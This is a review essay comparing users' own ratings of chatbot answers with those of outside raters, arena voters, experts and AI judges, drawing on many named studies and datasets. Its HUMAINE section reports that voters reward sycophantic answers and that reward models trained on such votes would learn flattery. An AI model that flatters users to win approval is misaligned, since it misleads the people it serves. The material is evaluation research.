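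Outsiders were better placed to judge correctness. He and colleagues had given them the private list of the player they were judging, so they could check that player's statements, while the person in the chat could only guess. Outsiders gave the rule-based program, which always told the truth, 4.4 for correctness and the better neural network 4.1. The people who had played with the programs gave both 4.0.

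*Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?* (Cho, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar flattening of scores. Participants played the author of a heated Reddit comment while an AI moderator tried to calm them over three turns. They then scored the moderator on whether it was specific and fair, and whether it made them more cooperative and respectful. Four observers answered the same questions about each finished conversation.

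Observers and participants gave the moderators built on GPT-4 similar scores for being specific and fair, but observers gave them significantly lower scores for making the user more cooperative and respectful. Observers rated the weaker moderators, built on older dialogue models, higher than participants did. Cho and colleagues conclude that observers can't accurately judge how effective a moderator is.

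That conclusion assumes the participants' own reports are accurate. They were playing a part and describing their own change in attitude, and nobody checked whether they behaved any better afterwards. They may have felt an effect that did not show in their words, or they may have rated generously. Careless observers would also bring the scores closer together, since someone clicking at random rates every moderator the same on average.

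*Analyzing Differences in Subjective Annotations by Participants and Third-party Annotators* (Komatani, Takeda and Okada, 2023) compares users' ratings with those of outsiders who could see the user's face on video. Participants chatted in Japanese for 15 to 20 minutes with an on-screen character whose lines a hidden operator chose. Sixty of them then watched their recordings and rated how much they had been enjoying each exchange. Five outsiders rated the same recordings.

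The correlation between a participant's enjoyment ratings and the outsiders' average was 0.43 for the typical participant, but it ranged from 0.01 to 0.79 across participants. For a questionnaire about the whole conversation, which 155 participants filled in, the correlation was 0.34. Agreement was higher on whether the conversation had been unsatisfying (0.38) than on whether it had been cooperative (0.07).

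Komatani and colleagues think outsiders judge from a simpler impression than participants do. A single underlying factor, roughly whether the conversation went well or badly, accounted for 79% of the variation in the outsiders' answers to 18 questions but only 48% of the variation in the participants'. Their explanation is plausible and fits what He and colleagues found. But the 79% comes from averages of five outsiders, and averaging removes individual quirks that remain in a single participant's answers. Part of the difference would therefore appear even if each outsider's impression were as complicated as the participant's.

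### Users rate the help, outsiders rate the text

Users and outside raters sometimes differ because they are answering different questions. Lee and colleagues had 39 crowdworkers edit news summaries written by four language models. They rated TextDavinci, one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, 4.2 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the smaller TextBabbage 3.4. They changed about 12 words in each TextDavinci summary and 16 in each TextBabbage summary.

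Eighteen outsiders who judged the unedited summaries reached a different result from the editors. They found 89% of TextBabbage's summaries consistent with the article, against 65% of TextDavinci's. TextBabbage copied much longer stretches of the original, which helps avoid errors but evidently made its summaries less useful to the editors.

The editors rated how useful the tool was, while the outsiders rated whether each summary was accurate, relevant and coherent. The system fed each editor's earlier corrections back to the model as examples. Over a session, editors had to change TextDavinci's summaries less and less, and TextBabbage's more and more. An outsider who saw the summaries one at a time couldn't have noticed this. On the other hand, roughly a third of TextDavinci's summaries contained something the article didn't support, and we can't tell from a helpfulness score whether the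 editors caught it.

A crossword experiment in the same paper suggests that users do miss such errors. Lee and colleagues gave 350 crowdworkers half an hour to work on a puzzle with help from one of the four models. People working with TextBabbage rated it more helpful, fluent and enjoyable than others rated the two models without instruction training, although its lead in helpfulness over one of them was tiny. Yet they filled in only 47% of the letters correctly, the lowest of the four groups, compared with 55% and 56% for people using those two models. On one of the five puzzles, people with TextDavinci were more likely to call their model helpful but did significantly worse.

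Lee and colleagues suspect that players missed the model's mistakes because they were fluent and confident. TextBabbage told one player that the United States had won the 2018 World Cup. Crosswords offer some protection that most requests to an assistant lack, because a wrong answer often won't fit the grid. An answer key, rather than an outsider's opinion, revealed what the users had overlooked.

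The paper's metaphor-writing task provides weak evidence of the same kind of disagreement between users and outsiders. Users were most satisfied when working with TextDavinci, whose sentences tied for the lowest rating from outsiders. With 32 users and seven outsiders, none of those differences was statistically significant.

### Why the figures differ so much

| Study | What the user was doing | What people rated | Outsiders compared with users |
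|---|---|---|---|
| Bodigutla and colleagues | Giving commands to reach a set goal | One reply | Correlation 0.76 |
| Bodigutla and colleagues | The same, with other goals | The interaction so far | Correlation 0.32 |
| Komatani and colleagues | Chatting with no task | Enjoyment of each exchange | Correlation 0.43 |
| Svikhnushina and Pu | Acting out an emotion | The whole chat | Correlation 0.32 |
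| Chu and colleagues | Asking their own questions | The whole conversation | Same grade 33%, or 62% with the top two merged |

How closely outsiders can reproduce a user's rating probably depends most on whether they can see the user's goal. When the user's words contain the standard for success, as with Alexa, an outsider can apply it. But outsiders can't tell from a transcript how much someone enjoyed a chat about travel.

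Agreement also depends on whether people rate single turns or whole conversations. Chu and colleagues found that outsiders matched users on 39% of single turns and 33% of whole conversations, or 68% and 62% with the top grades merged. To grade a whole conversation, a rater has to decide how much each part counts, and users seemed to give the early turns more weight. Chu and colleagues also tried to predict which of two conversations a user had found satisfying. Predictions based on outsiders' grades for individual turns were correct 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 86% to 88% for predictions based on the user's own turn grades. Some of the consistency between users' turn grades and conversation grades comes from the procedure, because they graded the turns just before grading the whole conversation.

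The result also depends on how agreement is measured. An exact match on five grades is a strict test, because it counts a 3 against a 4 as a failure. Correlation doesn't penalize an outsider who is always one grade too strict. Merging grades is more lenient still, but if most conversations are good, two raters who call nearly everything satisfactory will often agree without having noticed the same things. The 62% and the 0.43 therefore can't be ranked against each other.

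Outsiders must agree with one another to reproduce users' ratings reliably, but agreement isn't enough. Svikhnushina and Pu's crowdworkers agreed so little that a low correlation with users was inevitable. Komatani and colleagues' outsiders, as a group, rated whole conversations quite consistently, yet their average rating still correlated with participants' ratings at only 0.34. Chu and colleagues' outsiders became nearly unanimous, but their ratings stayed about as far from the user's as before.

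Most of these studies also leave out users' own needs, which an outsider is most likely to miss. The Alexa users had goals from a list, and the participants in the empathy and moderation studies were playing roles. Only Chu and colleagues had people bring their own needs to an assistant, so the other studies may overstate how well outsiders would do on private or complicated requests.

### Newer systems

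Several studies from 2026 suggest that reproducing users' ratings is still hard, although they compare outsiders with each other or with simulated users, not with the people who had the conversations. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators read pairs of conversations and chose the system that a simulated user would find more satisfying, or called it a tie. Two annotators gave the same answer 47% of the time (kappa 0.19). Leaving out ties raised this to 65% (kappa 0.30).

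*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) reports a similar result for satisfaction in conversations with recommendation systems. Alpha among outsiders was 0.28 for satisfaction and 0.14 for how human the system seemed. Averaging the outsiders' satisfaction ratings raised their estimated reliability from 0.30 for one person to 0.69 for the group.

It can be hard to tell from a log even whether a task got done. Two people who labelled real chatbot conversations for *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) agreed on whether the task was completed in 62% of them (kappa 0.25). Much of the disagreement came from conversations with no real task, such as a user typing "Hi" and leaving after the reply. One annotator tended to count these as completed and the other did not, while the user presumably knew whether they had wanted anything.

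Raters with customer service experience might come closer to the user's own rating. *UXBench* (2026) had people with more than three years in Chinese call centres judge whether a response would satisfy the user, with no examples or calibration beforehand. Their experience might make them better at spotting an annoyed customer, but it wouldn't tell them what a particular user had left unsaid.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) comes closest to isolating that missing knowledge. It tests AI agents that operate a computer for simulated users, each played by a language model that has a full account of what the user needs and reveals it through conversation. Two human annotators rated 990 results using the dialogue, the agent's final answer, the titles and addresses of the open web pages and, where there was one, the user's profile. They did not see the original task. Their ratings agreed more with those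 of an AI judge that was also outside the conversation (kappa 0.52 and 0.60) than with the simulated user's. The outsiders' ratings were reasonable given what they could see, but the simulated user, which knew what was needed, was better at telling successful results from failed ones.

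## How often do experts agree with arena voters?

Arenas avoid two weaknesses of those studies, because visitors type whatever they like and the models are usually recent. Visitors vote on answers to their own prompts, so a researcher can show the same prompt and answers to an expert and compare the expert's choice with the visitor's.

In the checks arena teams have published, experts agreed with the voter 72% to 86% of the time, or 56% in one count that included ties. Agreement between two experts was usually at most a few percentage points higher. But high agreement can mean little when one of the two models is plainly better.

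### What an arena vote records

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the site that most others have copied. Visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and can choose one, call a tie or vote that "both are bad". They can also keep chatting before deciding. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't sway it, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people.

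Arena voters write their own prompts but may not need the answers. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try out the latest models. Someone without a landlord might ask for a message to one just to see which model writes better, and would judge the two drafts much as a stranger would. But people testing a model often ask something they already know the answer to, which should make them better at catching errors than someone who needed to ask.

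In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) found signs of this testing among people who uploaded images to Chatbot Arena. The site also lets visitors chat with one model they choose, without voting. These direct chats contained more homework, coding and diagram questions, while the battles that people voted on contained more captioning, humor and creative writing. The researchers suspect that people use direct chats for their everyday tasks. If so, arena votes underrepresent the requests that matter most to users.

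### Two experts check 160 votes

Chiang and colleagues drew a random sample of 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo, all now obsolete. Their experts were Berkeley graduate students, who saw the prompts and answers without knowing which model wrote which answer. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

The experts agreed with the voters 72.8% to 83.1% of the time. They agreed with each other on 89.8% of the Llama battles and 79.4% of the GPT-3.5 battles. According to Chiang and colleagues, the experts agreed with each other 5 to 10 percentage points more often than with the voters, mostly because voters made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

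The Llama battles fit that explanation. If a voter misses an error that both experts catch, the experts will agree with each other and disagree with the voter. In these battles, the experts agreed with each other 12 to 17 percentage points more often than with the voter. The GPT-3.5 battles fit the explanation much less well. One expert agreed with the voters 83.1% of the time, more often than with the other expert. The other expert agreed with the voters 73.8% of the time, so on average the experts agreed with the voters about as often as with each other.

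Chance could account for some of this. Even if each comparison used all 160 battles, the margin of error on these percentages would be about six points either way. GPT-3.5 may also have made fewer glaring errors than Llama-2-13B, so the choice would have depended more on taste.

High agreement between experts also doesn't prove that they were right and the voter wrong. Both experts had looked up the same kinds of facts, and neither knew why the voter had asked. They could therefore agree because they misread the prompt in the same way as easily as because they caught the same mistake by the voter.

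### What the percentages hide

GPT-4-Turbo was much the strongest of the three models, so raters could agree often without noticing the same things about any particular answer. Voters preferred it to Llama-2-13B in 81.2% of battles, and the first expert did so in 89.4%. If the two had chosen independently at those rates, they would still have agreed on

0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 74.6%

of battles. In fact they agreed on 72.8%. The next table repeats this calculation for every pair of raters. Kappa here measures how far they agreed beyond both tending to prefer GPT-4-Turbo.

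| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Raters | Actual agreement | Expected from win rates | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Voter and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | −0.07 |
| Llama-2-13B | Voter and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 0.18 |
| Llama-2-13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79.1% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voter and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voter and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% | 0.42 |
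| GPT-3.5-Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 75.6% | 0.16 |

These kappas are rough because the win rates and agreement rates may treat ties differently. Still, in the Llama battles, once you knew that GPT-4-Turbo usually won, the expert's choice told you almost nothing more about the voter's choice. Agreement about which model usually wins is enough for a leaderboard, but 72.8% agreement is much weaker support for training a reward model on individual pairs than it appears.

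Chou and colleagues' check is more informative because it covered many pairs of models. Three PhD students labelled 100 battles. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the voter 72% of the time and with each other 77% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 56% and 59%. The experts therefore agreed with the voter slightly less often than with each other, but they didn't reliably agree with each other either.

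Experts and users agreed more closely on how the models ranked. Four students labelled 516 battles in all, and the ranking from their labels had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with the ranking from users' votes. With so few expert labels, sampling error alone would have kept the correlation below 1.

Leaving out ties removes a large share of the votes. In 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that ties made up 35% of votes between unrelated models, 43% between different sizes of one model, and 44% between different versions of one model. "Agreement without ties" therefore ignores more than two in five votes when a developer tests a new version against the old one.

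Bakshi and colleagues found that when voters picked a winner between two related models, their votes were more one-sided than the models' overall scores implied, which suggests they weren't always guessing. Llama 3 70B, for example, beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Voters seem either to call close pairs a tie or to notice the few details that differ. Nobody has asked experts to rejudge a large sample of such pairs, so it isn't clear whether they would notice the same details.

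### When the voters are specialists

Some newer arenas recruit voters who know the subject they are asking about, which narrows the usual gap in expertise between voters and the experts who check their votes.

On SciArena, researchers ask questions about the scientific literature and compare two long answers with citations. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *SciArena*) first collected votes from 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour's training. For 400 of these comparisons, a second specialist in a closely related field also judged the answers and agreed with the original voter 82% of the time. Agreement ranged from 78% in the humanities and social sciences to 87% in healthcare. When voters judged their own comparisons again after at least two weeks, they made the same choice 94% of the time, so changes of mind explain only part of the disagreement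 between specialists.

These researchers were also more willing to choose one answer over the other, calling a tie or rejecting both in only 11% of votes. This may be due to training as much as expertise.

Three of the paper's authors reviewed a sample of the later votes from the wider research community. They left out 17 comparisons because they didn't know the subject well enough. Of the other 133 votes, they considered 74% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong. They were judging whether each vote was defensible rather than which answer they would have chosen, so they would probably have voted differently in more than 9% of cases.

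*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming arena that runs both models' programs and lets voters click through the results, so they don't have to guess whether the code works. Two programmers, each with more than five years' experience, rejudged 470 sessions, running the code themselves. One agreed with the original voter 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, about as often as they agreed with each other (83.2%).

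This is the best result for arena voters, and it makes sense if voters elsewhere misjudge answers mainly because they can't check them. But these voters weren't typical, since all the sessions had at least two turns, the voters had run code, and some were volunteer experts following guidelines. Zhuo and colleagues' kappas with the voter, 0.61 and 0.72, also aren't comparable with those in the table. They correspond to a chance agreement of about 50%, so they include agreement that arises simply because raters prefer the stronger model.

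Medicine offers less direct evidence. Clinicians on the MedArena platform vote on answers to their own medical questions. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,571 of these votes. Voters took a median of 55 seconds per pair of answers. Some of their comments show close checking. For example, one voter pointed out that an answer cited a reference that didn't exist. But no second clinician judged the same pairs, and Wu and colleagues warn that persuasive wrong answers could win too many votes.

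In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) took questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool, and had other physicians in the relevant specialties compare the answers. Two physicians judging the same pair agreed 74% to 77% of the time, but weighted kappa was only 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the five criteria and 0.09 on the fifth, whether a reader could verify the answer. Feng and colleagues call most of these values "moderate to high", which overstates the agreement. OpenEvidence sent out the surveys, and its answers ranked first in the study.

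Even raters matched to the subject often disagree with each other. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts comparing AI-written research ideas agreed on overall quality in 56.8% of pairs, though the ranking of models barely changed when the researchers dropped half the experts at random. If experts differ this much on open-ended work, an arena voter who disagrees with one of them isn't necessarily wrong.

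### Do voters reward answers that merely look good?

In 2025, Surge AI argued that visitors to LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) skim answers for a couple of seconds and then choose whichever is longer, more heavily formatted and more confident. The company reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge sells human-rated data to AI developers, so it stands to gain if they stop trusting free votes from the public.

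In one of its examples, a voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. The rejected answer had pointed out the difference. The vote is hard to defend even if the voter had an unstated purpose, because anyone substituting one pan for the other would need the correct size.

Surge's 52% disagreement rate is much harder to interpret, because Surge doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them or whether reviewers could call a tie. If it counted ties, the rate is fairly close to the 44% that Chou and colleagues found between users and experts when they counted ties. If Surge looked only at clear choices, its reviewers agreed with the voters less often than they would have by chance, and no other check found agreement nearly that low for clear choices.

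There is better evidence that some people vote without reading. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes an arena that ran for four days, online and at a research conference on language models. The organizers threw out 394 of 1,685 votes (23%) for failing checks such as whether the voter had had time to read both answers. Voters passed 100 of 102 attention tests, but one answer in each test was off topic, which a voter can spot at a glance. Passing therefore doesn't show that someone would notice a wrong number.

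An answer's appearance matters to voters, but the measured effects are modest. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed 137,293 decisive votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, controlling for which models wrote the answers. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to 54%. Controlling for length and language as well reduced the figure for bold text to 11%. Longer answers had 8% higher odds, and answers with more varied vocabulary had 17% higher odds.

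In the fullest analysis, bold text was associated with 16% higher odds of winning the vote when the user voted after a single turn, but only 3% higher odds after several turns. Users who continue may have a real task and pay more attention to the content, or they may have seen enough of both models to judge them. Zilinskas and colleagues caution that users chose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

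Response length seems to influence voters more when a request has no right answer. In VisionArena, the coefficient for length, which measures how strongly it influences votes, was 0.46 for captions and 0.19 for homework questions.

Presentation influences specialists too, but some seem to look past it. MedArena's clinicians also favored bold text, though length had no clear effect once Wu and colleagues allowed for other features. SciArena's researchers preferred answers whose citations supported the text (a coefficient of 0.155) and marked down answers whose citations were irrelevant or contradicted it (−0.154). Zhao and colleagues contrast this with Search Arena, a general arena for answers that draw on web searches. Its voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones (0.27 and 0.29), giving credit for something they hadn't checked.

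### Can an arena correct for style?

Arenas have tried to deal with careless votes partly by detecting people who abuse the site. Chiang and colleagues tested a statistical filter on 25 users with repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as typing "hi" a hundred times, and 25 normal users. At its stricter setting, it flagged 13 of the first group and one normal user. Such a filter can catch spam, but not someone who asks a sensible question and believes a wrong answer.

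The other is style adjustment, which LMArena introduced in 2024. It adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model that developers also use for reward models:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (style of A − style of B)

The arena estimates γ and the models' strengths together from the votes. If an extra standard deviation of bold text goes with 19% higher odds of winning, γ for bold text is about 0.17. If a model always uses that much more bold text than an equally good rival and wins 54% of their battles, the extra wins don't raise its score.

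The adjustment can change a leaderboard greatly. On Compar:IA's live rankings in July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. But it had less effect on MedArena, where the adjusted and unadjusted scores correlated at 0.96.

It isn't clear that the adjusted rankings are better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the models' rankings with their results on seven capability tests that don't rely on arena votes. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation on all seven, although none of the differences was statistically significant. One possible reason is that stronger models also organize their answers better, so removing the effect of headings and bold text would also remove some of the real difference in quality. Users may also find a well-organized answer more useful, which is a good reason to vote for it. Zilinskas and colleagues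 say that separating these explanations would take an experiment that changes the presentation but not the content.

Even a perfect style adjustment would correct only the models' scores. The vote for the wrong cake pan would still be labelled a win in the data, and a reward model trained on the raw votes would learn from it.

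## How well do AI judges predict people's ratings of answers to their own prompts?

Checking votes by hand is slow and expensive, so developers often ask a language model to compare the responses instead. Like a human outsider, an AI judge works only from the text it receives. In recent tests, AI judges and other automatic predictors identified the response a user preferred about two-thirds of the time at best, compared with half for guessing. They did worse at telling satisfied customers from dissatisfied ones. In the largest study, none of the four judges beat a rule that assumed everyone was satisfied.

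### Three datasets, and the ratings they lack

Much of the evidence comes from three datasets in which participants rated the answers. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues first surveyed participants about themselves and what they wanted from an AI. Participants then held 8,011 conversations. In each one, up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two answers at each turn. Only the person who wrote a prompt scored the answers to it.

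Community Alignment is larger, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the dataset, in which participants chose the best of four answers, all written by Llama 3.3 70B. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 shared opening prompts, but a language model wrote those prompts, so all the raters were outsiders. Participants also wrote their own prompts, and for these the dataset has only the choice of the person who wrote the prompt.

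HUMAINE belongs to Prolific, which sells access to research participants and so has a commercial interest in showing that AI can't replace them. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes how participants in Britain and the United States pick a topic and send each message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns, they say which model was better overall and on four specific qualities, such as communication style. According to Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, 23,707 people had cast 50,769 votes with a clear winner by June 2026, covering 51 models.

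None of the three datasets includes another person's rating of the answers to a participant's own prompt. They can show how well a machine predicts users' own ratings, but not whether a human stranger would do better. If a predictor is right 66% of the time, it could be wrong in the other cases because it judges answers poorly, lacks information the user has, or is predicting inconsistent choices. Community Alignment's shared prompts show how much outsiders' ratings differ from one another, but not how much they differ from the ratings of the person who wrote the prompt.

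### Prediction levels off at about 66%

Prolific measured each HUMAINE conversation for length, structure, hedging, flattery and quality as scored by an AI, then trained models that predicted the vote correctly about 66% of the time. Tuning the models differently changed their accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Predictors that used a numerical summary of each text's meaning were right only 59% of the time, probably because such summaries capture what a conversation was about better than how well it went.

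The company then tried three ways to improve its predictions. First, it had an AI judge compare both responses side by side and pick the winner, and it also gave the judge the voter's reasoning from earlier votes. Accuracy changed by about a point. Second, it sorted voters into hidden groups with different tastes, which didn't help. Third, it showed a language model the voters' choices, asked it to explain them, and turned the explanations into features, such as whether a response committed to a recommendation. The explanations had sounded convincing only because the model already knew which response had won. When a model scored the responses for these features without knowing the winner, the new features lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

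The 66% is a better result than it seems because HUMAINE's pairs are unusually hard to judge. Petrova and colleagues used an algorithm that picks the match-ups whose outcome is most uncertain, so fewer pairs have one model that is much stronger than the other. Such uneven pairs largely explain why the graduate students who checked Chatbot Arena votes agreed with the voters.

Prolific writes of the other third of votes that "we are not claiming it's noise". The voter may have had a good reason that no predictor could detect, or might have chosen differently on another day. The company plans to have the same people judge the same comparisons twice to find out which.

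It is possible to work out what that test would have to show. Suppose 66% really is the limit, and every pair is like a weighted coin that lands on the favorite 66% of the time. Then people would repeat their own choice in

0.66² + 0.34² = 55%

of pairs. At the other extreme, people might be certain about 32% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, in which case they would repeat 66% of their choices. So if people turn out to repeat themselves much more often than 66% of the time, they have stable reasons that the predictors are missing.

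Prolific also offers a weaker argument for a natural ceiling. A single underlying factor, roughly how strongly the person preferred one model to the other, accounts for 65% of the variation in the five ratings. The company thinks the match with the 66% prediction accuracy is "probably not a coincidence". But the share of variation explained and the share of votes predicted correctly are different quantities, and random guessing gets half the votes right. A predictor that knew each person's general impression perfectly would get nearly all the overall votes right.

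### Does it help to know who is voting?

Prolific reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain about 1% of how people judge. The only 1% figure it describes in detail is for how much people wrote in optional comments, a rough measure of engagement. But demographics were also almost unrelated to people's style of judging, with an association of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

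Demographics can still affect a leaderboard even when they are little help in predicting any one vote, because a slight preference averaged over thousands of voters can move a model several places. In the earlier HUMAINE data, Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among British people aged 55 and over.

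People differed consistently in how they reached a decision. In about 42% of votes, nearly all the specific ratings favored the overall winner. In another 41%, some qualities decided the vote and the others were tied, and in 17% the voter preferred the loser on at least one quality. Prolific divides these three groups into narrower patterns, such as choosing the friendlier answer even when it accomplished less. On average, people repeated their own patterns 2.7 times as often as expected by chance. A person's past votes also helped predict whether they would call a tie, but not which response would win.

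Asking people what they want doesn't improve predictions much either. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalyzed ratings from 1,396 PRISM participants, who had said before chatting how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. A model that ignored individual differences correctly predicted which of two responses the participant rated higher in 65.8% of pairs. Chen and colleagues added the stated priorities in four ways, and the changes in accuracy ranged from −0.23 to +0.02 percentage points. The most useful personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 points, while a better statistical method with no personal information raised it by 1.11.

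Participants who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that other participants thought were strong on it, so people weren't necessarily wrong about themselves. But it's hard to tell from a general priority how someone will react to concrete features such as length, which had the strongest association with ratings of any feature Chen and colleagues measured. Knowing that the tenant values helpfulness wouldn't settle whether they want the firm letter or the three friendly lines, but knowing that they had complained about long answers before might. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded length less.

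PRISM may also have too little data on each person. Chen and colleagues found signs of stable differences in how much people valued length, but the typical participant had only six conversations. Estimates of a person's tastes from one half of their conversations had a correlation of 0.02 with estimates from the other half. The correlations were nearly as low even in simulations where people really did differ by the estimated amount. A longer history of each person's conversations might therefore be more useful.

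The similarity between PRISM's 65.8% and HUMAINE's 66% is not good evidence of a universal limit. PRISM's 21 models varied more obviously in quality, and Chen and colleagues' model had information about which of them wrote each response. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) found that reward models trained on PRISM also relied heavily on traces of which model wrote an answer. Part of the accuracy on PRISM therefore comes from recognizing models that most people liked. Community Alignment removes this shortcut because all its answers come from the same model.

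One study did find that AI judges predicted people's ratings clearly better when given information about their past ratings. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 6,474 replies that 90 people had rated from 1 to 5 while planning recipes, gifts, trips and courses of study. Judges without information about a person's past ratings had correlations of 0.13 to 0.21 with that person's ratings of the replies, far below the 0.58 that GPT-4 reached on acted emotional conversations. A judge given a summary of the person's ratings on other tasks reached 0.36.

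Most of that gain probably comes from learning how generous each person is, since simply reusing a score the same person gave in a similar earlier situation reached 0.33. Generosity helps predict a score, but not which of two responses someone will prefer, because it raises both scores. This would explain why personal history improved predictions for Wang and colleagues but not for Prolific. Within PRISM, Chen and colleagues likewise found that a participant's other ratings improved predictions of their scores but not of their rankings. The judge with the summary did learn more than generosity, since it was clearly better than the reused scores at finding replies that had dissatisfied the user.

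### How much do voters reward flattery?

HUMAINE also estimates how much people reward sycophancy when they judge answers to their own prompts. Prolific had an AI model score each response for sycophancy. A response one standard deviation more sycophantic than its rival had 33% higher odds of winning, which turns an even chance into 57%. Adjusting for each model's overall strength reduced the increase to 12%, or a 53% chance. Achieving the user's goal counted for more, with 28% higher odds per standard deviation after the same adjustment.

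Prolific attributes the estimate's fall from 33% to 12% to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, which seems backwards. If the weak models were the flatterers, flattery would tend to go with losing, and adjusting for model strength would make its effect look larger. For the estimate to shrink, the models that usually won must have scored as more sycophantic. But Prolific also states that the models that rely on flattery are near the bottom of its rankings, so either the scores or the explanation needs rechecking. The sycophancy scores are also outsiders' ratings, and a user who needed encouragement might not agree that a response was flattering them.

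If the 12% figure is roughly right, a reward model trained on the raw votes would reward sycophancy too much, though even one trained on perfectly adjusted votes would still reward it to some extent.

Longer answers had no such advantage in HUMAINE, where their odds of winning were about 4% lower after the same adjustment. In PRISM, longer answers earned higher ratings. The median PRISM answer was only 57 words, so a longer one may have had room to say something useful.

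### Shoppers with a question about a product

Participants in all these datasets were paid to chat, whereas customers of Trendyol, Turkey's largest online marketplace, had real questions about things they might buy. In *Whom to Trust?*, Türkmen and Keleş (2026) studied about 150,000 of these customers' exchanges with the company's assistant, which bases its answers on sellers' earlier answers to similar questions. Customers gave the answer to their own question a thumbs up or down and, if dissatisfied, could choose one of four reasons. AI judges then rated the answers using the same options. The last three columns show the share of each rater's complaints that were for a particular reason.

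| Rater | Agreement with customers | Kappa | Incomplete | Misleading | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | – | – | 62% | 14% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 64.5% | 0.15 | 37% | 62% | 0.2% |
| o4-mini | 72.5% | 0.23 | 45% | 53% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5% | 0.20 | 46% | 53% | 0.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.0% | 0.27 | 59% | 39% | 0.8% |

Customers were satisfied 77.2% of the time, so always predicting a thumbs up would have matched their ratings more often than any of the judges did. That rule would never find a bad answer, so 75% agreement is weak evidence that a judge can. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four AI judges likewise predicted users' satisfaction with personalized research reports no better than always guessing the more common verdict.

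The judges hardly ever called an answer unclear, and most of them complained more about misleading answers than incomplete ones. They may often have been right about misleading answers, because they could see the earlier questions and answers that the assistant had drawn on, and customers couldn't. A shopper who doesn't yet own a drill, for example, can't easily tell that the assistant has its voltage wrong. When the earlier questions and answers had little to do with the customer's question, 61% of customers were still satisfied, but the judges approved only 35% to 53% of the assistant's answers.

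The judges' instructions also caused some of the disagreement. Türkmen and Keleş told the judges to reward the assistant for saying "I am sorry, I don't know" when the earlier answers were no help. A customer who gets that reply learns nothing and could fairly call it incomplete. The same instruction applied when a customer made a request, such as asking the seller to send the red version. Customers were satisfied with 74% of the replies to their requests, while Claude and Gemini approved 88%. The judges were partly checking whether the assistant had followed company policy, which customers don't care about.

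### Privacy, judged by people who hadn't written the request

*User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025), a study of privacy, compares AI judges with human "users" who were themselves outsiders. It took 90 situations from an existing test, each with a task such as answering an email using notes that contained private details. GPT-5 wrote the responses, and 94 participants each rated five of them for helpfulness and privacy. The participants hadn't written the requests and didn't know the people involved, so the study can't show how closely their ratings or the AI judges' would match those of someone whose own details were at stake.

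The five AI judges' ratings correlated with participants' average ratings at between 0.24 and 0.68, depending on the judge and the question. Participants often disagreed with one another (alpha 0.36), which limits how high these correlations could be. If that alpha held for each question, the average of five people's ratings would have a reliability of about 0.74, and a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only about 0.86. Disagreement among participants therefore can't account for the lowest correlations.

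Some of the judges' mistakes were oversights rather than differences in taste. In one case, Emily had asked John for job-hunting tips, but the response was about their friend Alex's interview. Four of the five participants noticed the problem, while the five AI judges, rating the response five times each, called it helpful all 25 times. In another case, a judge reported that a situation contained no sensitive financial information, though it included credit card details.

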